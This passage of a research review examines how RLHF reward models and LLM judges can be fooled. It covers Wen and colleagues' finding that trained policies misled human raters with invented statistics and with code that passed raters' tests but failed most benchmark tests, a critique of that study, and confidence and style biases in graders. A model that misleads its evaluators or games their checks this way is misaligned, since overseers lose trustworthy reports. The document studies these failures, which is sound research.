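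Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering policy. One used a "task-specific" reward model, fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used a "general" reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule instead. Programmers in a pilot study had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. The programmers' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

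Human subjects then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage available. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, approval is the share of all outputs the subjects judged correct, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they judged correct.

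| Setting | Rise in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the policy's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the subjects hadn't stopped trying. Wen and colleagues attribute the change to more convincing errors. In a question about open-access publishing, for example, the trained policy invented economic statistics, and a subject cited them as a reason to agree. The trained policy's programs were harder to read, and some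 passed every test a subject wrote while failing most of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work, but after examining the code they concluded that major bugs might explain much of the result. On QuALITY, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they could not tell which answer was right and could judge only how convincing the argument sounded. The policy received the passage, but the software had cut it so short that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 per cent of the examples to have too little information left to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced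 the experiment, the policy ended up giving the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. On APPS, the software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as part of the design, because human raters often work with incomplete information too. That is true of many raters, but Wen's paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits, and its reward models were given less information than the subjects who later judged the answers.

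Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original setting, it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. With the passage available, the policy earned more reward by learning to answer correctly.

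The re-run included no human subjects, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy's remaining errors were more or less convincing than before. It also didn't cover the programming result or the task-specific reward model that produced the 24.1-point rise, even though that model lacked the passage too.

It isn't clear which change made the difference. Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages and again withheld the passage from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the lack of a reasoning step may have contributed to the original decline. Chandna and colleagues had a tight computing budget and did not test these separately.

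They agree that, in theory, optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, and they think it is a plausible risk for future models. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how often it happens in ordinary training on annotators' labels, and they expect the true effect to be smaller.

The criticism weakens the claim about ordinary RLHF much more than it weakens the findings about raters. Careful readers with the passage in front of them and money at stake accepted 65 to 70 per cent of the trained policies' wrong answers, and more than 40 per cent even before training. The bugs may explain why the policy learned to argue so persuasively for wrong answers, but they don't explain why people believed it. If these verdicts had been preference labels, they would have rewarded many false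 answers.

### Do raters prefer confident falsehoods to hedged truths?

A common claim about RLHF goes further, holding that raters often choose a slightly wrong answer without hedges over an accurate one with them. DeVilling (2025) makes this claim in *The Polite Liar*, citing a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues. DeVilling also cites a comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to physicians'. But, as DeVilling acknowledges, that study did not evaluate accuracy separately, so it cannot show a preference for falsehood.

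A direct test would pair a hedged true answer with a confident false one, keep everything else the same, and count how often raters chose each. Hosking and colleagues didn't run this test, but they found that the cautious answers got the lowest quality scores and that quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. They couldn't tell which caused which. Many cautious answers were also less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious produced a disclaimer that it didn't know much about sloe gin, followed by an explanation of how to make ordinary gin. A rater who cares a great deal about truth may still give that answer a low score because it doesn't answer the question.

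*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of hedging. Its 210 participants, who weren't preference raters, judged an AI system's moves in a puzzle from the messages that came with them. They accepted 73.7 per cent of correct moves when the messages were hedged and 79.0 per cent when they were generic. But they were also better at telling correct moves from wrong ones with hedged messages, so their acceptance of wrong moves must have fallen by more than 5.3 points. When the system's own measured uncertainty determined whether a message was hedged, however, participants did not show the same improvement and accepted only 60.1 per cent of correct moves.

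A rater who can't check an answer also has some reason to distrust hedges. In the tests for *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. Choosing the confident answer can therefore be an honest attempt to choose the true one. It just doesn't work very well, because 75.3 per cent of wrong answers carried no hedge either. As a way of separating right answers from wrong ones, hedging had an AUC of 0.56. (The AUC is the probability that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.)

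The measurements support a narrower claim than DeVilling's. Raters overlook more errors in assertive answers and give lower scores to answers that sound unsure. This could produce labels that favour confident falsehoods even if every rater would choose the true answer once they knew which it was. Giving such raters evidence should change their labels, but it wouldn't change the labels of raters who simply enjoy confidence.

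### From labels to reward models

Even a complete understanding of the labels would not be enough to predict what a reward model learns from them. Suppose labelers usually prefer true answers when they can judge the question and confident answers when they can't. A reward model might learn to predict what a labeler will believe, and so reproduce both patterns. Or, if its base model contains more factual knowledge than the labelers have, it might learn that true answers usually win and treat the labelers' mistakes as noise. It would then score true answers higher even on questions the labelers got wrong.

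Mistakes that many labelers share make the first outcome more likely. If the training data contain few such mistakes, both rules fit almost equally well, and the outcome depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn. Reward models may also have a bias towards confident wording that does not come from the labelers, and studies of raters cannot detect it. A reward model can be more accurate than its labelers only if it can identify a correct answer that they missed.

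## Can a grader recognise correct answers it could not give?

A grader that has no answer key and can't look anything up has to rely on its parametric knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is plausible that such a grader can usually reward correctness only on questions it could have answered itself, but there are exceptions. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking the answer only requires multiplying 83 by 97. People also recognise names they could not have recalled.

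### A judge that answers the question silently

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turned the suggestion into a formula. They studied software that repeatedly revises an AI agent's written instructions and keeps a revision only if it raises the agent's score. Computing that score normally requires an answer key, and they wanted to predict when an LLM judge could replace it.

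In their model, a judge silently works out its own answer, then gives the answer it is grading a score of 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The answer being graded doesn't influence the judge's own. The judge's answer is correct with probability $c$, the judge's competence, and otherwise is equally likely to be any of the $k-1$ wrong answers.

A correct answer therefore scores 1 with probability $c$, the chance that the judge has also solved the question. A wrong answer scores 1 with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$, the chance that the judge has made the same mistake. With four options and a competence of 0.7, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1.

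To find the AUC, draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and count a tie as half a win. The correct answer wins outright with probability 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The two tie with probability 0.34, because both score 1 in 7 per cent of cases and both score 0 in 27 per cent. The AUC is therefore 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. In general, it is 0.5 plus half the difference between a correct answer's chance of scoring 1 and a wrong answer's, which simplifies to

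$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

The AUC depends on the question format as well as the judge's competence. The same judge would have an AUC of only 0.70 on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always agree. Free text allows so many mistakes that two independent ones almost never match, and the AUC approaches $(1+c)/2$, or 0.85. A judge whose competence is $1/k$, the rate of blind guessing, gives a 1 to right and wrong answers equally often, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. Random noise in the scores moves the AUC closer to 0.5 but never past it.

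The assumption that mistakes scatter evenly is optimistic, since models trained on similar text often fall for the same wrong answers. Chen and colleagues write $\rho$ for the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong answer it is grading. The formula then becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + c - \rho}{2}$$

If the four-option judge with competence 0.7 shares all its mistakes with the policy, $\rho$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.70. A judge with competence 0.4 still does much better than guessing, and its AUC is 0.60 if its mistakes are independent of the policy's. If it shares them all, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the AUC is 0.40, so it ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not. A judge of this kind therefore needs competence above the guessing rate, but that isn't enough. A reward model and a policy built from the same base model seem especially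 likely to share mistakes.

### How well the formula holds up

Chen and colleagues tested the formula while revising instructions for Claude Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. The larger Claude Sonnet graded Haiku's answers, but an answer key decided which revisions to keep, so the grades could not affect Haiku's later answers. To measure each judge's competence, they had it answer the questions itself and counted any it did not finish as wrong.

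Mixing easy and hard questions can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose an agent gets 90 per cent of the easy questions right and 10 per cent of the hard ones, and a judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the judge gets an AUC of 0.90 without reading the answers. Chen and colleagues removed this effect where they could by comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. They couldn't do this for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because Haiku had answered each question only once.

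| Questions | Judge | Options | Competence | Highest AUC the formula allows | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 5 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual | Sonnet | Free text | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual | Haiku | Free text | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 4 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 4 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

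Because shared mistakes and noise both lower the AUC, the formula gives a ceiling, and four of the five results lie below it. Haiku exceeds it on GPQA-Diamond. Differences in difficulty may have inflated the measurement, or Haiku may be better at solving a question when it has someone's answer and reasoning to read. To account for the whole excess, its competence while grading would have to be about 0.69 instead of 0.54. (Chen and colleagues write that 0.66 would be enough, but their formula then allows only 0.77.)

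They accept that a result above the ceiling doesn't refute their model, since a judge may be better at grading than at answering. This makes the ceiling hard to test. They also ran four judges from other model families on the same three sets of questions, and under the formula, four of those twelve results are above the ceiling. Two are on the factual questions, where differences in difficulty could explain the excess, and the other two are close to chance.

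The prediction that judges fail near the guessing rate is easier to test and better supported. On the mathematics questions, where guessing would give 20 per cent, the four judges answered between 8 and 21 per cent correctly and graded with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-flash, answered 73 per cent of GPQA-Diamond correctly and graded it with an AUC of 0.76, but on mathematics it answered 8 per cent correctly and had an AUC of 0.31. It did not finish three quarters of the mathematics questions, so its true competence may be higher. Beating the guessing rate isn't enough for good grading, since two smaller judges answered 37 and 42 per cent of GPQA-Diamond correctly but graded it slightly worse than chance.

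Published benchmark results can exaggerate a judge's competence. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0 per cent when Chen and colleagues left out the questions it didn't finish and 62.6 per cent when they counted them as wrong. Its accuracy was 54.7 per cent on similar but newer questions, which were less likely to be in its training data.

### What an answer key adds

If a judge's competence limits its grading, giving it a correct answer key should help most on questions it can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Annotators with finance degrees marked 1,200 answers from six language models, using a correct answer key. Five of the models then acted as judges. The paper measured their agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for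 chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

A human-written key generally made no significant difference to a judge's grading on questions the judge had answered correctly, but the kind of key mattered a great deal on questions it had answered wrongly. When GPT-4o used its own answers as the key, its kappa for choosing the correct answer from a pair was 0.78 if those answers were right and 0.14 if they were wrong. A weak judge with a good key can also outperform a strong judge without one, as Qwen 2.5 7B did against the much larger GPT-4o.

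When a judge has an answer key, its grading depends on the key's accuracy rather than its own ability to answer the question, and it has the simpler job of comparing two texts. It doesn't matter much who wrote the key, since GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human-written keys once people had confirmed that they were correct. But unchecked keys are risky. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 of the original MT-Bench keys, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. Comparing texts still takes some skill, because programs that simply chose the answer most similar to the key did worse than the weakest language model.

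Their results also fit the formula's prediction about shared mistakes. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was largest when they had no key or used their own answer as the key, and smaller when they had a human-written key.

Developers sometimes hope to correct a judge's biases with a small number of human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

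Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, chose questions that a model could hardly answer from memory. They computed the answers to 755 questions from 45,441 records of perovskite solar cells. Some questions required a figure from one paper, while others required medians or trends across hundreds. Six systems built on the language model Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4 per cent were correct. Three judges graded them with the answer key, with the passages or database queries that the system had used, or with neither. The AUC in the table is calculated from the two error rates.

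| Judge | Information | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Passages or queries | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | Passages or queries | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.57 |
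| Qwen3-8B | Key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | Passages or queries | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.60 |

Qwen3-14B without a key was barely better than chance. Retrieved evidence helped the two smaller judges somewhat but did almost nothing for Opus, probably because eight passages can't establish a median across hundreds of papers. With the retrieved evidence, Opus judged 20.8 per cent of answers correct, almost exactly the true share, but only because it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted about as many wrong ones.

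One of the six systems answered without consulting any literature, and only 4.2 per cent of its answers were correct. Without an answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9 per cent of this system's wrong answers and ranked it the best of the six. The judge and the system were the same model, so shared mistakes may explain part of this. They can't explain all of it, because the smaller Qwen3-8B accepted even more of the wrong answers, 91.3 per cent.

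Opus's AUC of 0.79 without help is surprisingly high for questions of this kind. Han and colleagues didn't measure how many of the questions Opus could answer itself, so the figure can't test the formula. Opus may have achieved some of that AUC by recognising which sort of system had written an answer, since the system with database access was right 52.6 per cent of the time and the others at most 19.6 per cent. Opus did no better than chance on comparisons between materials and on trends over time. It also accepted 46.6 per cent of the database system's wrong answers. That share fell to 26.0 per cent when Opus saw the queries and to 0.8 per cent when it saw the key.

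A key can make grading worse, but it improved accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which only one is correct. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) evaluated 14 "decision models", which return probabilities in a single pass without writing anything. This makes them more like a standard reward model than most LLM judges are. GPT-5.6 wrote one reference answer per question, and the decision models checked whether other answers agreed with it. The reference raised accuracy from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent for a model called Jev, and from 66.6 to 88.0 per cent for Kev-4B, the weakest model.

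On RewardBench 2, where the models had to choose the best of four answers, seeing a reference answer lowered the accuracy of the four strongest decision models. Jev's fell from 81.7 to 75.4 per cent. The ten weaker models improved, though some only slightly. A likely reason is that a reference works best when a question has one right answer, and RewardBench 2 includes requests with no single right answer, so a response can differ from the reference without being wrong. Following the reference then causes strong graders more errors than it prevents, whereas weak graders may still benefit from it.

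Another of Subramanian's comparisons shows how much a judge without an answer key can gain from time to work on the question. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, scored 65.6 per cent on JudgeBench when it gave its verdict immediately and 84.0 per cent when it reasoned first. Its weights, and therefore its knowledge, were the same in both cases. Reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, against 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. Standard reward models also judge without writing out any reasoning, so on questions that need several steps, their scores may not reflect everything their networks could work out.

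### Where answering and judging come apart

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven language models answer questions from 21 tasks and then mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. They found only a weak connection between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly. If the models silently solved each question when grading, the questions they answered correctly would largely be the ones they graded correctly.

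In their results, models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges, and every judge scored higher on the questions it had answered correctly. These findings seem to support the idea of a silent solver, but judges also call too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Other models can often answer the same questions a judge can, so a judge that accepts nearly everything will score well on those questions.

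Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between answering and judging for each of eleven judges on three datasets, holding constant whether the graded answer was right. Of the 33 correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues, a judge with a competence of 0.7 would show a correlation of about 0.8 if each question had ten options and 60 per cent of the graded answers were correct. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the judges' correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

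This is good evidence that judges don't usually work by solving the question and comparing answers. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that a judge's own competence limits how well it can grade, because the typical failure was to miss errors the judge had the knowledge to catch. When strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B graded wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves, they scored only around 60 per cent. In the terms introduced earlier for reward models, this resembles indifference more than ignorance, since the model could produce the right answer but didn't use it in grading.

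To make judges use what they knew, Lin and colleagues gave each one its own earlier answer as a key. The correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the key improved grading only for judges that had answered more than half the questions correctly. Less accurate judges were often checking correct answers against their own wrong ones.

A judge that reliably recognises answers it could not have produced would be a real exception to the ceiling. This should happen whenever checking is easier than solving, and Chen and colleagues name several such cases. A judge may be able to reject a physics answer because its units are wrong, or a proof because one step doesn't follow, without knowing how to solve the problem. A detailed marking scheme or outside evidence can also make checking easier. Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with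 a single answer that a judge grades without such help.

Isolated facts offer few shortcuts of this kind. If a statement dates a treaty to 1648, a reader who doesn't know the date can't check it from the statement alone. But a judge might still recognise a name or date it couldn't have produced, and Haiku's unexpectedly good grading on GPQA-Diamond may be an example. A judge's own knowledge therefore probably limits its grading most on obscure facts and least on problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

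### When the key contradicts the judge's knowledge

An answer key helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) tested whether judges use the key when it contradicts what they learned in training. They took questions from four datasets and gave each one a real key and a false key, with a full-sentence answer to match each. A judge should accept the answer that matches the key it is given and reject the other.

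Lee and colleagues made some of the false keys by randomly swapping the right answer for another of the same type. For example, the false key to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. GPT-5 wrote other false keys as plausible mistakes, such as one in which Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

All thirteen judges did well with the real keys, but most of them did much worse with the false ones. The drops were largest for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. These are the results for seven of the judges, where "think" marks the version of a model that reasons at length before it answers:

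| Judge | Accuracy with the real key | Accuracy with the false key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% |

With a false key, a judge that always followed the key would score 100 per cent, and a well-informed judge that ignored it would score 0. A judge can score near 50 by rejecting most answers or by accepting most of them. GPT-4o accepted only 14.0 per cent of the answers that matched the false key and 14.5 per cent of the true answers, as if an answer had to agree with both the key and the model's own knowledge. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted 92.7 per cent of the answers that matched the false key and 76.0 per cent of the true ones, as if agreeing with either were enough.

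The judges followed plausible false keys more often than random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22.0 points with plausible swaps and by 48.7 points with random swaps. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, and prompting helped only a little. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the key, its accuracy still dropped by 34.1 points on random swaps. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict increased the drop to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o cited its own knowledge to justify overriding the key.

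The small drops for GPT-5 and Qwen-3-30B-think are therefore unlikely to come just from writing out more reasoning. Reasoning training may also make models better at treating the key as a rule for the task, separate from what they would answer themselves. The results for Qwen-3-30B support this, since the thinking version lost 13.8 points and the ordinary one 49.3. But the thinking version of the 4-billion-parameter model lost almost as much as the ordinary version, so reasoning training doesn't seem to be enough if the model is too small. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether reasoning training made the difference.

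### What the swapped keys reveal about beliefs and preferences

Swapping the answer key changes the grader's information but not the answers being graded, so it tests whether beliefs and values are distinct in the grader's behaviour. It is also close to the three-measurement calculation described earlier, with acceptance rates instead of scores.

With the real key, GPT-4o accepted the original SciQ answers 97 percentage points more often than the swapped ones. With the false key, this lead shrank to 0.4 points, whereas a grader that relied only on the key would have shown a 97-point deficit. Half the difference between the two leads gives a weight of 0.48 on agreement with the key. Half their sum gives the original answers an advantage of 0.49 that doesn't depend on the key. For GPT-5, the weight is 0.93 and the advantage only 0.02, so it behaves much like a grader whose facts a developer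 can replace.

The calculation's main assumption probably fails, because a false key doesn't change the judge's credence as proof would. This explains the result better than the literal reading, which is that GPT-4o strongly prefers the original answers for reasons unrelated to truth. Two other findings by Lee and colleagues support this explanation. Judges followed the key less when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and they followed it more on facts that change quickly, which are less likely to be firmly stored in a model's weights. A simple preference for certain answers would not produce this pattern.

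Lee and colleagues also tested questions where a judge's own answer differed from the real key, using the judge's answer as the swapped key. The gap in accuracy between the two keys almost disappeared, which they take as evidence that judges can follow a key that agrees with their existing knowledge. But the real key contradicts the judge on these questions, so if judges overrode every key they disagreed with, they should have been noticeably more accurate with the swapped key. Perhaps judges have low confidence in their answers to many of the questions they get wrong. In one example, about the word for the separation of church and state, the key is "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism", and a judge could reasonably accept either.

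A judge can be right to override a key. Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges deliberately wrong keys, including one that confused annuities with individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the confusion in its written verdict and accepted the correct answer. If a key is only evidence about the world, a well-informed grader should doubt one that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, however, the key defines what counts as correct, and the judge's task is to apply it. The drops show that a developer can't reliably replace most of these judges' facts by putting new ones in the prompt. They don't show that facts and preferences are inseparable inside the network, because a judge could store its beliefs separately and still grade by them when the key contradicts them.

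The practical harm depends on which facts need replacing. Judges followed the key most readily on fast-changing facts, which developers most often have to update. They followed it least readily on stable, well-known facts, so a long-standing error that a judge had learned from many sources would probably be the hardest to correct with a key.

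## Tests that change the tone and keep the facts

A test can also keep an answer's claims and change only its tone, the opposite of swapping the answer key. A confident tone can raise a grader's credence $p$, the style term $s$, or both, as it can with human raters. Most experiments measure only the combined effect.

### Identical answers, different confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, started from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They added an instruction to state a confidence score from 0 to 10, and then appended a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the answers. They drew the scores at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. There were four conditions:

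| Condition | What the reward model compared |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The chosen and the rejected answer, without scores |
| Confidence reversed | The chosen answer with low confidence and the rejected one with high confidence |
| Chosen with confidence | Two copies of the chosen answer, one with high and one with low confidence |
| Rejected with confidence | Two copies of the rejected answer, one with high and one with low confidence |

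The reward models usually preferred the chosen answer when there were no scores, but they preferred the rejected answer far more often when the scores were reversed. Between two copies of the same answer, they consistently favoured the one with high confidence, whether it was a chosen or a rejected answer. Every reward model tested had this bias, some much more strongly than others, and it was weaker when Leng and colleagues left out the instruction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still lists overconfidence among the problems of state-of-the-art reward models.

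One of the rejected answers is a sensible account of how to wash, polish and vacuum a car, so "rejected" doesn't mean false here. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a confidence score on better and worse answers rather than on true and false ones.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, both for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for training a policy on reward scores. PPO-M retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached, using the loss

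$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,\text{high}) - r(y_c,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,\text{low}) - r(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

which teaches it to favour high confidence on chosen answers $y_c$ and low confidence on rejected answers $y_r$. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r' = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(q - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the answer with its confidence line removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $q$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below, full confidence subtracts a point and zero confidence adds one.

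These results are for one policy, Llama3-8B, answering multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA without reasoning first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUC measures how well the policy's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. MT-Bench, scored out of 10, measures general quality.

| Training | Calibration error | AUC of confidence | Accuracy | MT-Bench |
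|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% | 7.34 |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% | 8.00 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% | 7.81 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% | 8.05 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% | 7.87 |

The third row isolates the damage done by the uncorrected reward model, which scored a policy that stated its confidence during training. This policy's confidence had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six test sets, so it gave almost no indication of which answers were right. Both corrections reduced the calibration error with little loss of quality, although a stronger adjustment in PPO-C improved calibration at the expense of some quality. The gain in AUC is less certain. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M raised the AUC on three of the six sets and lowered it on the other three, although Leng and colleagues describe the gain as consistent.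 Much of the improvement seems to come from policies stating lower confidence in general, rather than from their confidence better separating right answers from wrong ones.

Neither correction uses an answer key. PPO-M uses the labelers' choice as a proxy for correctness, and PPO-C uses an above-average score. If the reward model prefers a false answer, both will reward the policy for stating it confidently. PPO-C also compares scores across different prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure that those scores are comparable.

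### Rewriting an answer's style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of style: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate that feature. Rewriting also introduces small unintended changes. To avoid having these changes on only one side of the comparison, they had the model rewrite the exaggerated answer back into an ordinary one, and compared the two rewrites instead of using the original.

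Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a grader prefers the exaggerated answer in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ record the human majority in the same way. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the grader picks the exaggerated answer, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A grader can have the same skew as the majority and still be miscalibrated. If each picks the exaggerated answer half the time, but independently of the other, they disagree on half the pairs.

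Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges. The graders preferred the structured answer in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer one in 60.1 per cent. Across all five features, they conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. The reward models' miscalibration exceeded 50 per cent for vagueness and jargon, so on those pairs they agreed with people less often than random choice would have.

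Structure had the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration, about 15 per cent for the reward models, because people liked the lists too. In the later *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, two annotators preferred formatted text to plain prose with identical content only 57 per cent of the time, while four of five LLM judges preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time on the same pairs. That check covered only 30 pairs, and its judges were not the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, so how much people like lists remains uncertain.

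Part of the skew comes from the training data. In a sample of the Skywork data, when only one of two answers had a list, labelers chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model can turn a modest tendency into a strong one. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and the grader's preference averaged +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people.

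To weaken the rule, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness and jargon, by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Results for structure and sycophancy got slightly worse, because the models had not favoured them more than people did and the extra training overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

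These tests use human preference as the standard, not truth, and the rewrites don't keep the facts entirely constant. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific answer says that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing visceral fat, while the vague one says that it "helps with weight". The vague answer gives less information, so less of it could be wrong. A grader that can't check either claim would be right to rate the vague one as more likely to be true, so even the preference for vagueness isn't purely a matter of taste.

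### Crossing truth with tone

To find out how much confidence outweighs an error, an experiment has to vary truth and tone independently, so that true and false answers each appear in confident and in hedged wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with a benchmark called EMBER. Part of it consists of instructions with one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o inserted phrases of certainty or doubt into the answers, and people checked the results. Judges saw each pair in both orders and picked the correct answer without a key. The table gives the share of correct picks:

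| Judge | Both plain | True assertive, false hedged | True hedged, false assertive | True hedged, false plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 89.4% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 88.4% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 93.5% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 93.1% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 94.8% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

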